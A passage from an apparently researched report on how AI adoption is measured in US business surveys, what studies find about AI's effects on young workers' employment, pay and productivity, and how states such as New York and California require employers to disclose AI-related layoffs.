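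Weighting by size or sector also cannot correct for attitude. A manager who is comfortable with online forms may also be comfortable with chatbots, which would make the published rate too high. A fast-growing technology firm may be too busy to reply, which would make the rate too low. The bureau has no direct measurement of these errors, but it could get one by putting the BTOS question on the compulsory annual survey and comparing the answers. Until then, the trend is probably more reliable than the level, because the same kinds of firms are likely to ignore each round.

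### Why other surveys find more AI

Allen compared the BTOS with two other American surveys from late 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey is an academic survey of individuals. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs, goes to senior executives.

| Survey | Replies | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | About 20,000 businesses per round | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
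| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 people | Generative AI for the person's job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Any of several technologies, including robotics and machine learning | Firms with 78% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Text generation with large language models | Firms with 54% of workers |

Part of the gap comes from counting workers instead of firms. If 99 firms have five employees each, one firm has 505, and only the large one uses AI, then 1 per cent of firms use AI, but that firm employs just over half of all workers. Similarly, American firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 per cent of all firms but provide 56 per cent of jobs. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the BTOS replies by employment, the adoption rate rose from 18 to 32 per cent.

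Allen thinks that differences in who takes part and in the unit of analysis explain most of the variation. These differences explain the higher figure for individual workers fairly well, but not the 78 per cent. Even among the largest firms in the BTOS, only 37 per cent reported using AI, so no mix of firm sizes could produce a figure of 78 per cent. The broader list of technologies must matter, and executives may feel some pressure to report that they are keeping up. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the government's form, but Goldschlag cites an analysis of BTOS respondents by job title which suggests that this makes only a modest difference.

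Payment records also give a high figure. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service by September 2026. However, these records cover only a payment company's own customers.

Surveys that include other countries raise similar problems. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included researchers from the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Atlanta Fed, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but on average for only an hour and a half a week, so a high adoption rate can go with very little use.

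The British government publishes its own survey, combined with in-depth interviews. The latest edition, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it, what firms spend on it and how firms expect their workforce to change by 2030. Questions about intensity are useful because a firm where one person tried a chatbot and a firm that rebuilt its customer service around one would both answer yes to the main BTOS question.

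### What firms report about staffing

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). Two years earlier, the figures were 94.6, 2.8 and 2.6 per cent. Firms' own reports therefore show no sign of widespread job losses, or of decreases becoming more common relative to increases.

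These percentages could be shares of all businesses or only of those using AI. In the first round only about 5 per cent of businesses used AI, so 5.4 per cent of all businesses could hardly have changed their staffing because of it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues confirm in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* that the base was firms using AI. For the second round, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* refers to decreases in "only 2% of firms". About one business in 280 cut jobs because of AI if that again means 2 per cent of users, or about one AI user in nine if it means 2 per cent of all businesses. The first reading seems likelier because it matches the earlier round.

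Employment can also fall when more firms report an increase in jobs than a decrease. Suppose that, among 1,000 firms using AI, 23 each hire two extra people and 20 each cut 30 jobs. Employment falls by 554. The bureau doesn't ask how many jobs firms added or cut, so its survey can't rule out a case like this.

The question also requires managers to estimate what would have happened without AI. A firm that does not replace staff who leave might report a decrease, or might not connect its smaller workforce with AI.

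Firms reported much more change in tasks than in jobs. In the first round, 27 per cent of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks. In the second, 66 per cent of firms using AI did so only to support tasks that employees still did. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

Bonney and colleagues also examined which firms cut jobs, though few did. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. Wider use by individual workers made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for those two factors. This fits the idea that AI's effect on jobs depends on whether a firm reorganises around it, but the correlation doesn't establish that reorganisation caused the cuts.

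Businesses have predicted their use of AI more accurately than its effect on their staffing. Early in 2026 the survey's respondents expected adoption to reach about 22 per cent within six months, and in late July it was 21.8 per cent. In the first round, about 12 per cent of AI users expected the technology to change their employment in the near future, but two years later only about 4 per cent reported a change. This comparison is rough because the survey had since broadened its question, which brought in many lighter users.

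That record is a reason to be cautious about the latest predictions. Nine in ten executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years. But on average, the executives expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent over the next three. Employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent.

### Proposed repairs

The Census Bureau can improve the BTOS without a new law, but the process is slow. The bureau tests a proposed question on people like those who will fill in the form, then seeks approval from the White House budget office. The U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* records that the last set of AI questions received conditional approval in May 2025. The questions reached businesses that November.

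In September 2026 the bureau proposed moving three AI questions into the regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). They concern generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees, and its effect on new employees. The last question would help identify firms that shrink by hiring less. Only businesses that report using AI would see these questions, which would also make the denominator of the percentages clear. The last known step is a 30-day public comment period, which ended in October.

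In a directive attached to the 2026 budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, including jobs lost and created. In March 2026 nine senators from both parties, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, wrote to the Labor Department, its statistics bureau and the Census Bureau to ask for better data from the household survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, a monthly survey of employers. The letter has no legal force, and in June its main ideas were still proposals, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026).

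The foundation drafted questions for two of these surveys. For the household survey, it suggested asking each month whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. An annual supplement would ask further questions, such as how many extra hours users would need without generative AI. The answers would accompany data on the same people's jobs, hours and pay. They would still not show what the employer had done, and the sample would still be too small for many occupations.

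The youth survey interviews the same people repeatedly over decades, and a new group of young Americans starts in 2027. If interviewers ask about AI from the first round, researchers could compare the later careers of people who began with similar education and income but used AI differently. The foundation's draft covers use at work, school and home, employers' and schools' attitudes to AI, and how respondents expect it to affect their prospects. However, the new group won't represent older workers, and the results will take years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was designing the questionnaire in June 2026 and planned to test it that year, so by December there was probably little room for new questions.

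Even people who want more data disagree about the senators' request to change the job openings survey. The senators wanted employers to report how many hires and layoffs were directly related to AI, and those workers' occupations. Goldschlag supports asking about AI but not about occupations. The foundation would rather not change the survey, because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month and a longer form might cause some of them to stop.

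Two bills would turn requests into legal requirements. One, the AWARE Act (H.R. 9381), from Tim Walberg, the Republican chairman of the House education and workforce committee, would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compile statistics on AI use in the workforce. Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection* notes that in 2019 Congress told the bureau to plan for collecting such data, and that the resulting report found policymakers lacked what they needed. The committee approved the bill in June 2026, the last known step.

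Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young introduced S. 4742, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), on 10 June. It would require the Census Bureau to keep AI questions in the BTOS and publish the results quarterly for ten years. The Labor and Commerce departments would report annually on AI and the workforce, and a new group would enter the long-term surveys every ten years. The bill would also require monthly figures on hiring and separations by occupation, which is the burden on employers that Goldschlag and the foundation advise against. It authorises "such sums as may be necessary", so funding would depend on a later decision. Its last known step is referral to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends. Banks has also introduced the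 AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which concerns a proposed research hub in the Labor Department.

Goldschlag and the foundation prefer to get occupations from records that employers already file. Nearly all employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance. Most states don't require the worker's occupation, but Washington State does. If the other states did too, statisticians could track small occupations using millions of records instead of a few hundred interviews. The federal government has limited power over what states collect, so it would have to legislate, pay for new systems or persuade them. The pay records don't show which firms use AI, but the BTOS does, and Goldschlag proposes linking the two. Statisticians could then compare hiring and departures at firms that use AI with those at firms that don't, without asking managers to guess the cause.

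## Studies of whether AI is changing jobs, pay and productivity

Surveys can show how many firms use AI, but managers are poor judges of what would have happened without it. Economists therefore look for AI's effects in records of employment and pay. These records rarely show who uses AI, so most studies rank occupations by exposure score, then compare how employment and pay changed in the most and least exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

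### From a list of tasks to an exposure score

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, a team that included OpenAI researchers, first circulated in March 2023. They used the Labor Department's occupational database, which lists the tasks in each job. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. In the version that later studies mostly use, a task scores 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

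Suppose an accounts clerk has ten tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for four of them, such as drafting payment reminders. Halving the time for another four would also require software connected to the firm's accounts, and AI would not help much with the last two. The clerk's exposure score is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

A high exposure score doesn't mean that a job is likely to disappear. A clerk might use the time AI saves to chase more debts, or the firm might need fewer clerks. The scores also vary substantially depending on which language model produces them, according to a working paper by Yin, Vu and Persico described in Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*. Careful researchers therefore try several measures. The think tank EIG (2025), for example, tested five.

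### The comparison in an equation

The standard method, difference-in-differences, works like the earlier comparison of call centres with and without a model. With many occupations and years, economists usually write it as a regression:

ln Nₒₜ = aₒ + bₜ + d × (Eₒ × Pₜ) + uₒₜ

N is the number of people working in occupation o in year t. Small changes in its natural logarithm, ln, can be read as percentages. The occupation effect, a, captures lasting differences between occupations, such as there being far more nurses than actuaries. The year effect, b, captures whatever affects all occupations equally in a given year, such as a recession. E is the occupation's exposure score. P is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, so E × P is zero before the release and equals the exposure score afterwards. The error term, u, captures the remaining variation. The researcher wants to know d, which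 measures how much more or less employment grew in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones after the release.

In an invented example, accounts clerks have an exposure score of 0.6 and electricians 0.1. After ChatGPT's release, employment falls by 2 per cent among clerks and rises by 8 per cent among electricians. Clerks' growth is 10 percentage points lower and their exposure is 0.5 higher, so d is −10 ÷ 0.5, or −20 points for each full unit of exposure. The year effect is 10 points, since 10 − 20 × 0.6 = −2 for clerks and 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8 for electricians.

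This calculation attributes the whole gap to AI. It is correct only under the parallel-trends assumption, that without AI, employment in the two occupations would have changed by the same percentage. Suppose a building boom caused 5 points of the growth in electricians' employment. Without the boom, their employment would have grown by 3 per cent, the gap would have been −5 points and d would have been −10, so the boom doubled the estimate. Researchers cannot test the assumption directly, but they can check whether employment in the two occupations moved together before the release. If it had already diverged, the assumption is doubtful.

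The method also measures only relative changes. If AI reduced employment by 3 per cent in every occupation, the year effect would absorb the loss and d would be zero. If one clerk in a hundred retrained as an electrician, the gap would widen even though nobody had become unemployed.

### The dispute over young workers

The most disputed result comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study that first appeared in August 2025. It uses data from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. The August 2026 update follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

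Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

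Firms in the sample mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs whatever their occupation's exposure, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure.

The Stanford team also used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model substitutes for a person's work or complements it. Where the substituting share was one standard deviation higher, employment of young workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. The complementary share had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but a higher share was associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers aged 41 to 49. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general slump in hiring would follow the way people use Claude.

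A possible explanation is that language models replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge. But that relationship was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it adds little independent support for this explanation.

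The result may not apply to the whole economy. The Stanford team compared its figures with the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey, which was within the margin of error. The gaps in the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed most in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson (2026) attributes part of the discrepancy to the bureau's revision of its population weights.

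The payroll sample also contains few firms with fewer than ten employees. If young programmers are joining start-ups instead of banks, ADP would record the jobs lost at banks but miss many of the new jobs at start-ups.

Another reason for caution is that the study's main estimate has changed between versions. Earlier versions emphasised an estimate adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which put the relative decline at 13 and then 16 per cent. The latest version emphasises the unadjusted estimate of 19 per cent. The adjusted estimates still mostly point to a decline, but their precision varies, and they were more sensitive to changes in how the team processed the data. The unadjusted estimate is easier to understand and requires fewer modelling choices, but it leaves more room for explanations other than AI.

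### What government and central-bank researchers found

Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on matched records of employers and their employees. These records do not list occupations, so Tucker compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones within states. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups and remained stable in less exposed industries.

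Tucker also attributes the decline mainly to hiring, which dropped immediately after the release. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because the workforce had shrunk. Suppose an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 100 in a quarter, a rate of 10 per cent. If employment falls to 880 and hires to 88, the rate is again 10 per cent, although 12 fewer people are hired.

It is hard to see how AI could have replaced so many recruits within months, because only about 5 per cent of American businesses reported using it a year after ChatGPT's release. Employers may have hired fewer people because they expected AI to do the work soon, or something else may have changed at the same time.

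Comparing occupations can miss people who never manage to enter the one they trained for. A computer science graduate who becomes a shop assistant does not appear in the figures on programmers. To avoid this problem, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, gave each college major an exposure score by averaging the scores of the occupations its recent graduates had entered before language models spread. If 60 per cent of a major's graduates became programmers with a score of 0.8 and 40 per cent became teachers with a score of 0.3, the major would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.6. Because the calculation uses earlier graduates, later changes in hiring can't affect the score.

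The researchers then followed graduates in the Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data, which link college records to jobs and earnings. The version of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) that the bureau published on 9 September found that, among the most exposed new graduates, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. These results cover the start of graduates' careers, so they don't show whether the graduates catch up later.

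Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration in the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. They examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, reasoning that AI use at work might by then be common enough to have a visible effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump relative to previous summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

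The two findings can both be correct. A graduate who works in a shop is employed, so unemployment can remain stable while earnings fall. The most exposed majors are also only part of each graduating class. If they made up a fifth of the class, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. But the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, reports evidence against a general shift into worse jobs. Its report *Class of 2026* shows that young graduates are less likely now than in 2017 to work in jobs that don't require a degree.

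In a European Central Bank study of the United States, *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) compared occupations where AI could more easily substitute for workers with those where it could not. According to 金融界's *欧洲央行研究：AI热潮对美国就业与薪资影响有限* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, jobs at high risk of substitution grew by about 15 percentage points less between 2019 and 2025, other things being equal. Employment in the most vulnerable occupations, such as economists and graphic designers, fell by over 4 per cent. Moder and Pommer also found that wages did not diverge.

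Much of the period from 2019 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, and it includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and sent office workers home. Comparing those two years therefore cannot show by itself how much of the gap language models caused. The study provides stronger evidence that employment shifted between occupations than that language models caused the shift.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged the effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. They thought most of the transition was probably still ahead. Their assessment, made mostly in June 2026, relies mainly on existing evidence, so its agreement with the other studies isn't an independent test of them.

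The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, is more sceptical. It looks for links between AI and employment or unemployment, and tracks the share of all workers in each occupation. The reasoning, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, is that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that these shares were changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

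### Why the totals hardly move

Much of the apparent conflict between the Stanford and Yale results arises because young workers in exposed occupations are a small share of all workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the workers in the ADP sample. In November 2022, about 57 per cent of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, which is at most 5.7 per cent of the whole sample. If their number falls by 11 per cent, total employment falls by at most about 0.6 per cent. Over the same period, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

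The effect is also hard to see among young workers as a whole. Lower employment in the more exposed occupations would alone have reduced their total employment by about 6 per cent, but growth in other occupations offset most of this, and the total fell by 1.9 per cent.

Yale's occupational mix also doesn't show shifts between age groups, because it combines workers of all ages. If a software firm hires experienced programmers instead of graduates, the number of programmers stays the same and the mix doesn't change, even though graduates have lost a way into the profession. Something like this may be happening in the ADP sample, where employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI.

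Firms that use AI can also grow. *AI and the US labour market*, Pension Policy International's reprint of an article by Moder and Pommer, describes a framework by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo. In this framework, technology displaces some workers but raises productivity, which increases demand for others. The article cites Hampole and colleagues (2025), who found that AI adoption raised total employment at American firms but that its effects varied widely by occupation.

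The effect on graduates still matters. If firms recruit fewer beginners for several years, they may later have too few experienced workers. That shortage would take years to appear in employment totals.

### Rival explanations

Occupations exposed to AI are more likely than others to be office jobs that require a degree and that people can do from home. Higher interest rates, remote work or disrupted schooling could therefore affect exposed workers more, even if AI had no effect.

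Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing exposed and less exposed occupations that were similar in other respects. The table below gives their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms they could follow from 2018. Each estimate is the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Occupational characteristics taken into account | Difference, percentage points | Standard error |
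|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms may postpone expansion and hire fewer beginners. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction jobs, which have low exposure to AI. Accounting for this sensitivity hardly changed the Stanford estimate. The measure of sensitivity is based on how rate changes before 2020 affected mostly goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on software firms.

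Tucker tested the effect of interest rates another way, by estimating how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. *You're (not) Hired* finds that such changes could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline in employment. If that share applied to the whole 12 per cent fall, it would explain up to 3 percentage points and leave at least 9 unexplained. Interest rates also stopped rising and later fell, while the Stanford gap continued to widen.

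Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer people who need less training. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. But Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

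Adjusting for education changes the Stanford result the most, cutting the estimate roughly in half. Some of the workers who were 22 to 25 in 2026 spent part of their school or college years in the pandemic, so employers might be reacting to weaker skills. But if AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting for degrees would remove part of AI's effect. The comparison is also difficult because no more than 35 per cent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations have a degree. The estimates with and without this adjustment are best treated as a range.

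With all three adjustments, the estimate is −8 points with a standard error of 5.7, giving a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −19 to +3. This result is compatible with both a large effect and no effect. Still, poor schooling can't easily explain why a similar gap appeared in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree.

The sceptics' strongest evidence is the timing of the decline. The Economist describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, who found that job adverts in occupations exposed to AI fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the fall started before ChatGPT. Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that outcomes for exposed workers were already getting worse. If hiring was falling before the technology arrived, the later fall may be part of the same trend.

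Job adverts are an imperfect measure, though, because employers can post jobs they don't intend to fill. The payroll data also suggest that the earlier decline was mostly the end of a boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned it roughly to its earlier level by November 2022, and the other 17 took it below that level, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

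This evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some exposed office jobs, but it doesn't show that AI caused the whole 19 per cent shortfall. The Stanford paper doesn't attribute all of it to AI either. According to Equitable Growth, its February 2026 version links declines before 2024 to general economic conditions instead of AI.

### Pay and productivity

Most of these studies find little effect on pay within an occupation. In the ADP data, base salaries changed similarly in more and less exposed jobs, even for young workers. Base salaries exclude bonuses and shares, which are large in some highly exposed occupations, so employers could be cutting pay in ways the data do not show. Employers may also find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries. Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

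These small effects are compatible with the 13 per cent fall in graduates' earnings because graduates can move into lower-paid occupations. Suppose programmers earn $80,000 and office administrators $50,000. If a fifth of the graduates who would have become programmers become administrators instead, the group's average pay falls from $80,000 to $74,000, or 7.5 per cent, although pay in each occupation is unchanged. A government that tracked pay only by occupation would miss this fall.

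One study found the opposite pattern, with lower wage growth and no effect on employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) applied difference-in-differences with occupation and year effects to 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on actual Claude use to define exposure. They reported a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and concluded that firms were keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

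That conclusion seems premature. The decline was 24.3 per cent for service workers, but there was no significant effect for top earners. If AI were holding down wages, one would expect well-paid office workers to be affected too, since many of them use AI heavily. Low-paid workers had unusually fast wage growth after the pandemic, and its end may explain some of the result. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, and their finding needs to be confirmed with other data.

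For the economy as a whole, productivity usually means output per hour of work. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the increase mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. They judge AI's contribution so far to be small.

Small national effects are compatible with the gains of 15 to 30 per cent that most workplace experiments find. If 40 per cent of workers use a language model for a tenth of their working hours, and produce 20 per cent more in those hours, total output per hour rises by 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Spread over three and a half years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If those workers used the model for half their hours, the gain would be five times as large.

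The actual gain may be smaller, because faster work on one task doesn't always produce more finished work. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait a week for the client to approve it. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, Rinehart (2026) noted that quality can stagnate or get worse when people rely too much on AI or use it for tasks beyond its abilities. Firms may also need to make other investments, such as new software and training, before they benefit.

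The evidence from firms is more favourable than the national figures. Moder and Pommer cite early evidence from the European Union that firms using AI had larger productivity gains and did not replace workers in the short term. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), calls the effect on workers' productivity mixed but generally positive. However, well-managed firms may adopt AI earlier and would probably have improved faster anyway, so comparing firms that use AI with those that don't can overstate the benefit.

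### Measuring use instead of exposure

Two firms can use AI very differently even if their workers have the same occupation and exposure score. A bank may forbid its programmers to use language models while a start-up uses the models to write most of its code. A study based on exposure scores treats both groups of programmers as equally affected. This tends to make the estimated effect of using AI too small if the firms' use of AI differs for reasons unrelated to employment. But the estimate can be too large if exposure also reflects remote work or education, so the overall direction of the error is unknown.

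Usage records are an improvement but incomplete. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) points out that the usage data in Yale's 2025 report came from a single tool. People who use Claude may do different work from those who use ChatGPT or Gemini. Usage records also don't show whether a user's employer later hired anyone.

Better employment records alone can't solve the problem. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) worked with California's employment department to follow unemployment insurance claims. Equitable Growth reports that claims increased among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, or who worked in San Francisco or in the technology sector. The claims are government records of job losses, but the tracker still uses exposure to identify the workers whom AI might affect. It is also likely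 to miss new graduates, who are at the centre of the dispute, because they usually lack the work history to claim benefits.

The most useful data set would frequently record the age, occupation and employer of nearly all workers, and link them to their employer's use of AI. The ADP data can't be linked this way because the firms are anonymous. Linking state pay records with the Census Bureau's business survey, as proposed, would come closer. Researchers could compare young programmers at firms that adopted AI in 2024 with those at firms that had not yet adopted it, and add records that help test the other explanations.

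| Explanation | Where hiring of young workers should fall most | Record to link to employment data |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Firms that have begun using it for beginners' tasks | Date of adoption and the tasks involved |
| Interest rates | Firms that depend on new borrowing | Company accounts and loans |
| Remote work | Firms whose experienced staff are rarely in the office | Days worked on site |
| Weaker schooling | Year groups whose education the pandemic disrupted most | College and school records |

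The effects of AI would still be hard to isolate with linked data, because firms choose when to adopt it. A firm that is already planning to shrink may adopt AI to save money. Another may stop recruiting a year before its new system is ready, so the fall in hiring would appear to come before AI. In a staggered roll-out, a large employer would give the tool to randomly chosen offices several months before the rest. This would deal with the first problem and reveal much about the second, but the employer would have to be willing to share the results.

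## Disclosure by employers and AI companies

Employers know when they started using a language model and which jobs they cut afterwards, and AI companies know what people ask their models to do, but government statisticians usually have neither kind of information. A few states now ask employers that announce large layoffs whether AI was a cause, and the Labor Department wants companies to share data voluntarily. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how people use their products.

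### Who has to file a layoff notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires larger US employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. A WARN notice gives workers time to look for another job and local agencies time to help them. Employers send it to workers or their union and to state and local officials, so a state can collect data on AI by adding a question to a form that employers already fill in.

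Some states have their own versions of the law. The federal thresholds in the table come mainly from SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, New York's from Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025), and California's from the text of its new law in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). Closures and relocations have separate rules.

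| Law | Smallest employer covered | Layoffs at one site that require a notice | Notice period | Question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 100 employees | 50 or more, if they are a third of the staff, or 500 or more | 60 days | None |
| New York | 50 employees | 25 or more, if they are a third of the staff, or 250 or more | 90 days | Checkbox since March 2025 |
| California | 75 people at the site | 50 or more | 60 days | Detailed statement from January 2027 |

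These thresholds leave out many job losses. If the call centre with 100 agents dismisses 20 of them after installing a model, it doesn't have to file under any of the three laws. A bank that dismisses 200 of the 3,000 people at one site would have to file in California but not in New York, because 200 is fewer than 250 and less than a third of the staff.

Notices also miss the fall in hiring that the payroll studies found, because a firm doesn't have to file one when it stops recruiting. They don't cover freelancers or workers at a foreign contractor either. California exempts film and broadcasting layoffs at the end of a project if the employer hired the workers only for that project. A studio that hires animators for one film at a time would therefore not have to file a notice if it hired half as many for the next film.

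### New York's checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labour department to collect data on AI and layoffs. Since March 2025, according to the National Law Review, the department has asked employers filing layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Employers that answer yes must name the technology.

No employer ticked the box on New York's layoff notices to report AI as a cause in the first year. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. Employers nationwide blamed AI for about 4.7 per cent of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025. The same share of the New York total would be about 1,300 workers.

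Either AI caused hardly any of these layoffs or employers didn't report it. An August 2025 New York Fed survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey provides some evidence for the first explanation. Very few firms reported layoffs because of AI. Some had scaled back hiring, and firms were more likely to retrain existing workers than to dismiss them. A firm has less reason to hide AI layoffs in a survey that doesn't name it than in a notice to the state. Still, the survey did find some AI layoffs, and it included many firms too small to file notices.

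The question is also vague. Before the department wrote it, Labor Commissioner Roberta Reardon told Bloomberg Law that an AI-related layoff would be hard to define (*AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*). If a bank merges two offices and uses a chatbot to answer some of the queries, its lawyers could reasonably attribute the layoffs to the merger. Lawyers also disagree about whether employers must answer the question. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said employers still needed clear guidance on whether it was.

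### California and Connecticut

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's more specific law, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but the text of the law sets no such date, and California laws normally take effect in January.

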